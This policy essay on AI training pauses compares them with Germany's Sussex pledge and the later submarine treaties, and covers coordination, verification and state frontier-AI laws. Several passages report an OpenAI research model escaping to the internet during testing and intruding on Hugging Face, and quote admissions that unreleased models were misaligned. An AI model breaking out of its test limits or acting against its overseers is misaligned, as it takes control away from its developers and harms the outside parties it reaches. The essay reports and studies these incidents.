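The suspension did not contradict what Anthropic had said in August, because the company was still training its models and had given up only one way of testing them. Some tests may become less realistic, since many customers use these models on the live internet, but this is far less of a setback than halting development would be. The suspension was also unrelated to the old pause commitment, which concerned models too dangerous to develop with the available protections. Anthropic suspended the testing because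 it had found a specific fault, as OpenAI had.

### Would a longer pause last?

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted at most about 25 days in total, and the first did not cover all training. A competitor that kept working could gain no more than a few weeks from them. OpenAI could also end each pause itself by making repairs, much as Google and Microsoft did after withdrawing faulty products. The pauses show that a leading developer will accept a short delay after a serious failure, even if its rival does not. They do not contradict Anthropic's February 2026 argument, which was about a developer that stops while others move ahead.

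It is harder to say whether competition made the pauses too short. The September incident suggests that OpenAI resumed training in August before its safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI could have misjudged them without any commercial pressure. Some of its decisions also suggest that it was not rushing to resume. It kept its largest run on hold after the first pause, and after the second it abandoned the model involved instead of resuming its training.

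The run that OpenAI kept on hold is more relevant. OpenAI was waiting for more evidence that its models were aligned, which no single repair could supply. Staff can test whether better barriers keep a model off the internet, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model will behave well in situations its developer has not thought of. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", so the company was prepared to keep working with models that had not passed such a test.

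Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause as a possible guide for the future. She argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, without setting a fixed length for the delay. That makes sense in principle, but it lets the developer decide when it has taken enough time. Freedman told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. These two problems make each other worse. If the evidence of safety is unclear, a careful developer has to wait longer, which lets its rivals get further ahead and gives its managers more reason to accept weak evidence.

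## How well does the German case fit AI developers, and what could make a pause last?

Like Germany's pledge, an AI developer's voluntary pause is fragile because whoever promised it can end it alone. The comparison is weaker in other respects, since a developer that pauses is not losing a war, and governments can compel it in ways that nobody could compel Germany. A pause would have a better chance of lasting if rivals stopped too, outsiders could check on it, and someone other than the developer decided when it ended. In late 2026 the leading developers were discussing arrangements of this kind but had not settled on one.

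### Published comparisons with submarine warfare

Researchers compared submarines with military AI years before OpenAI paused any training. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count submarine warfare among the failures of arms control. In their view, a limit on a weapon succeeds if governments want it and can keep it. Governments are more likely to want a limit if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. They are more likely to keep it if the rule is simple, their forces can obey it, each side can check on the others, and only a few countries need to agree. In battle, fear of enemy retaliation restrains armies more than foreign disapproval does.

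Submarines did badly on most of these tests. They were valuable weapons, and the rules allowed some attacks on merchant ships and forbade others, which is harder to follow than a plain ban. Scharre and Lamberth put most weight on the fact that a submarine became an easy target when it surfaced to give a warning, and they call the rules "essentially impossible" for submarines to obey. That is too strong, since German submarines did great damage in late 1916 while mostly following the cruiser rules. Germany dropped the Sussex pledge because its leaders wanted to sink even more ships. This matters for AI because clearer wording can fix a rule that is hard to obey, but not one that the people bound by it are no longer willing to accept.

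Lin (2017) writes that humanitarian motives were ignored when restrictions on submarines "compromised combat effectiveness", and that the laws of war might also be ignored once AI-enabled weapons are everywhere. This resembles what happened in January 1917, although Germany had held back more from fear of the United States than from humanitarian motives.

Bell (2025) also uses unrestricted submarine warfare, along with landmines and drone strikes, as a precedent for weapons that select their own targets. He finds that such technologies tend to weaken human control and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. All these writers focus on governments using AI in war, so their comparison applies most directly to limits on military use, such as Google's and Anthropic's. It needs more care when applied to a company that stops training a model.

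### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

Governments tried again to restrict submarine warfare after the First World War. Britain proposed a ban on submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others answered that the problem was how navies used them. A treaty drafted there never came into force. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the ship's passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. A 1936 protocol confirmed the rule, and Germany joined it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025).

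This treaty made the same promise as the Sussex pledge, without Jagow's reservation. It lasted only a few weeks into the next war. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the law. But Britain armed its merchant ships again, and now even an unarmed steamer could report a submarine's position by radio. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, Germany soon allowed attacks without warning on ships that were clearly hostile, sailed without lights near Britain, or used their radios after being stopped. It kept the ban on attacking passenger ships for longer. The United States, whose ultimatum had produced the Sussex pledge, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

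After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, to ten years in prison. The sentence included no time for breaking the submarine rules. The judges pointed out that the British and American navies had fought in much the same way.

The treaty fared no better than the pledge, which suggests that putting a promise in a treaty adds little when no court can enforce it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, reaches the same conclusion about arms control in general. It cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare" and found that one side's violations almost always led the other to respond in kind.

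### Where the comparison breaks down

Germany's leaders thought they were losing a war, so by the decision rule, restraint was worth little more to them than defeat. A developer that pauses for a few weeks risks losing customers and revenue rather than a war, so it should find restraint easier. Investors may not even object. When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying its next model and slowing the use of AI to improve AI, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest investors saw the delay as a disaster.

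In another respect, a training pause is more demanding than the Sussex pledge was. Germany kept adding submarines while the pledge was in force, but a developer that stops training stops building and falls further behind every week that its rivals continue. Many people in the industry also think more is at stake than sales. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the danger for a laboratory or country that slows down alone as "commercial, strategic and technological defeat". If a company's leaders believe that, their position looks more like that of the generals at Pless.

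The pressure for restraint is also different. Germany faced one powerful neutral country that could bring an army and a great deal of money into the war. Developers face employees, campaigners, customers and legislators, few of whom can do a large company comparable harm, so developers' promises are weaker than Germany's was while the American threat still worked. But critics who work separately can keep up steady pressure over small violations, which Wilson could not do with a single threat. The American government, the most powerful outsider, has pushed both for and against restraint. In 2026 it restricted the release of models it considered dangerous and punished Anthropic for keeping limits on military use.

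A sunk ship usually left survivors or wreckage, whereas a training run can restart without anyone outside the company noticing. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model was well ahead of Anthropic's best public model. Outsiders learned how capable these models were because Anthropic chose to tell them. Secrecy makes it easier to break a promise undetected and makes rivals suspect one another of doing so.

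Outsiders can still see the consequences of a failure. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. But detecting an accident like this does not show whether a company has secretly resumed training.

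The largest difference between the two cases favours AI pauses, because a developer has to obey the law of the country it works in, while no court stood above the German Empire and the United States could only threaten it. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's strongest models out of service. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Nolan reports that the suspension lasted several weeks and that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The order shows that a government can stop a leading developer from offering its main product, whatever its competitors are doing. It does not prove that a government could supervise a halt in training, because it concerned access to finished models.

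Anthropic noted at the time that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that had worried officials. The Australian article argues more broadly from this that governments can borrow the rules of nuclear arms control but can't enforce them, because the data, computing power and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy, whereas inspectors can visit a nuclear plant. This argument is persuasive for AI in general, but less so for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build.

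### Getting rivals to stop too

The simplest answer to competition is for rivals to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, would have developers halt jointly when tests of one company's model revealed dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing did not commit the respondents to anything, but the result suggests that the principle was widely accepted before the summer of 2026. Developers lacked a way to act on it without falling behind their rivals.

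On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that AI might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down.

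Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Fortune that they wanted to be able to pause later, but did not want a pause now. The signers did not ask anyone to stop, so their employers gave up nothing by supporting the statement. It still had some value, because senior people at competing companies had said publicly that they would find it easier to slow down together. Bethmann Hollweg never had such a statement from the British government.

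A promise can also depend explicitly on what rivals do. Lamberth and Scharre note that when Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 ban on poison gas, they declared that it would cease to bind them if any country broke it. Despite this escape clause, the armies of Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Each side could see whether the other had used gas and could retaliate with its own, so the clause gave both sides a reason to comply.

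Jagow's reservation of May 1916 made Germany's pledge to the United States depend on Britain relaxing its blockade, which Britain had no reason to do for the sake of a promise made to another country. OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, as Anthropic's did until 2026. This condition at least concerns the same kind of conduct as the promise, but the company judges its rival alone and often with little information. A stronger version would commit several developers to the same limit and let an independent body decide when one of them had crossed it.

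Accidents also endanger such promises. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September 2026 because of a technical failure. Under a badly drafted agreement, a rival might have treated such a failure as permission to end its own pause.

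### A shared limit and its weak points

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed measuring such a limit with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Developers would adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's scores, although he knew this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

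On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. Developers would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, raise the limit as safety methods improve, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and argued that without shared rules, careful companies would be left behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Sussex pledge also left these things out.

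Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he objected to relying on perplexity. It measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model learns from text, and takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows. It therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, and developers could manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

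Kaplan's objection is serious, and the Arabic pledge had a similar gap because it left out freighters. But the most obvious alternative, a limit on computing power, has a gap too. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that were the most advanced of their time. A perplexity limit would at least account for such efficiency gains. Several measures together would be harder to evade than any one alone, but also harder to agree on.

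### Checking that companies keep their word

Without arranged checks, AI companies have left only patchy public evidence that they kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The eight commitments covered matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and none was a promise to pause. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 54 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero.

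These scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret would have scored zero, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish anything. Some of them hardly develop models. But this uncertainty supports the study's main criticism, that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. More than a year after most companies had signed, outsiders often could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or kept it without saying so.

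Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and require public evidence, such as a report after six months. A precise pause commitment would specify which kinds of training must stop and which models it covers. OpenAI's August pause applied only to reinforcement learning on its latest models, so other training would not have violated it.

Governments often resist inspection because the openness that reassures a rival can also expose their own weaknesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a halt led by the United States and China, acknowledges that its checks could leak sensitive information. Among companies, independent auditors could reduce this problem by confirming that a training run had stopped without telling competitors how it worked.

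### Deciding when a pause ends

The Sussex pledge had no fixed terms for ending it. Such terms make it harder to drop a promise whenever the people in charge change their minds. The terms can set a date, which is easy to check but doesn't show whether ending a pause is safe, or a standard of evidence, which is more useful, though people may disagree about whether it has been met.

Amodei's plan of 30 November relies mainly on dates. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay is longer than OpenAI's two training pauses combined, but it covers only one stage of work on one model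 and leaves Anthropic free to keep improving its existing models.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. According to Parekh, who cites Reuters, Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier developer. The difference suggests that Anthropic thinks it could wait much longer if its competitors had to wait too.

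A waiting period cannot by itself establish that a model is safe. Pachocki's proposal is better in this respect because it makes further progress depend on people's ability to monitor what models do. But if each company decides for itself whether it can monitor its models well enough, commercial pressure can still shorten the pause. A minimum waiting period followed by an outside review would be harder to cut short.

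### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

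These laws turn some voluntary promises into duties. In California, a developer can no longer quietly ignore a commitment in its framework to stop training under certain conditions. But it can still rewrite the framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within the 30 days SB 53 allows. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, when the law was already in force. New York and Illinois also rely on frameworks that developers write themselves, so a company there will be bound mainly by its current promises. The fines are a weak deterrent too, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that meets the New York law's revenue threshold.

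SB 53 is also limited by its definition of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to McCandlish, many leading models may fall below that threshold. The law still covers any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, but some of its duties apply only to those models.

The sponsors of the three laws do not think they are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (September 2026) called on developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not say how companies should avoid the antitrust claims that such an agreement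 could bring.

A federal law could settle that question and replace the developer's own promise with a rule it cannot rewrite. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of Congress had circulated a bipartisan draft bill, and OpenAI had published its own blueprint. But an American law would not stop developers in China. A halt that covered both countries would need an agreement between governments and, like the submarine rules of 1936, would depend on each government's continued support.
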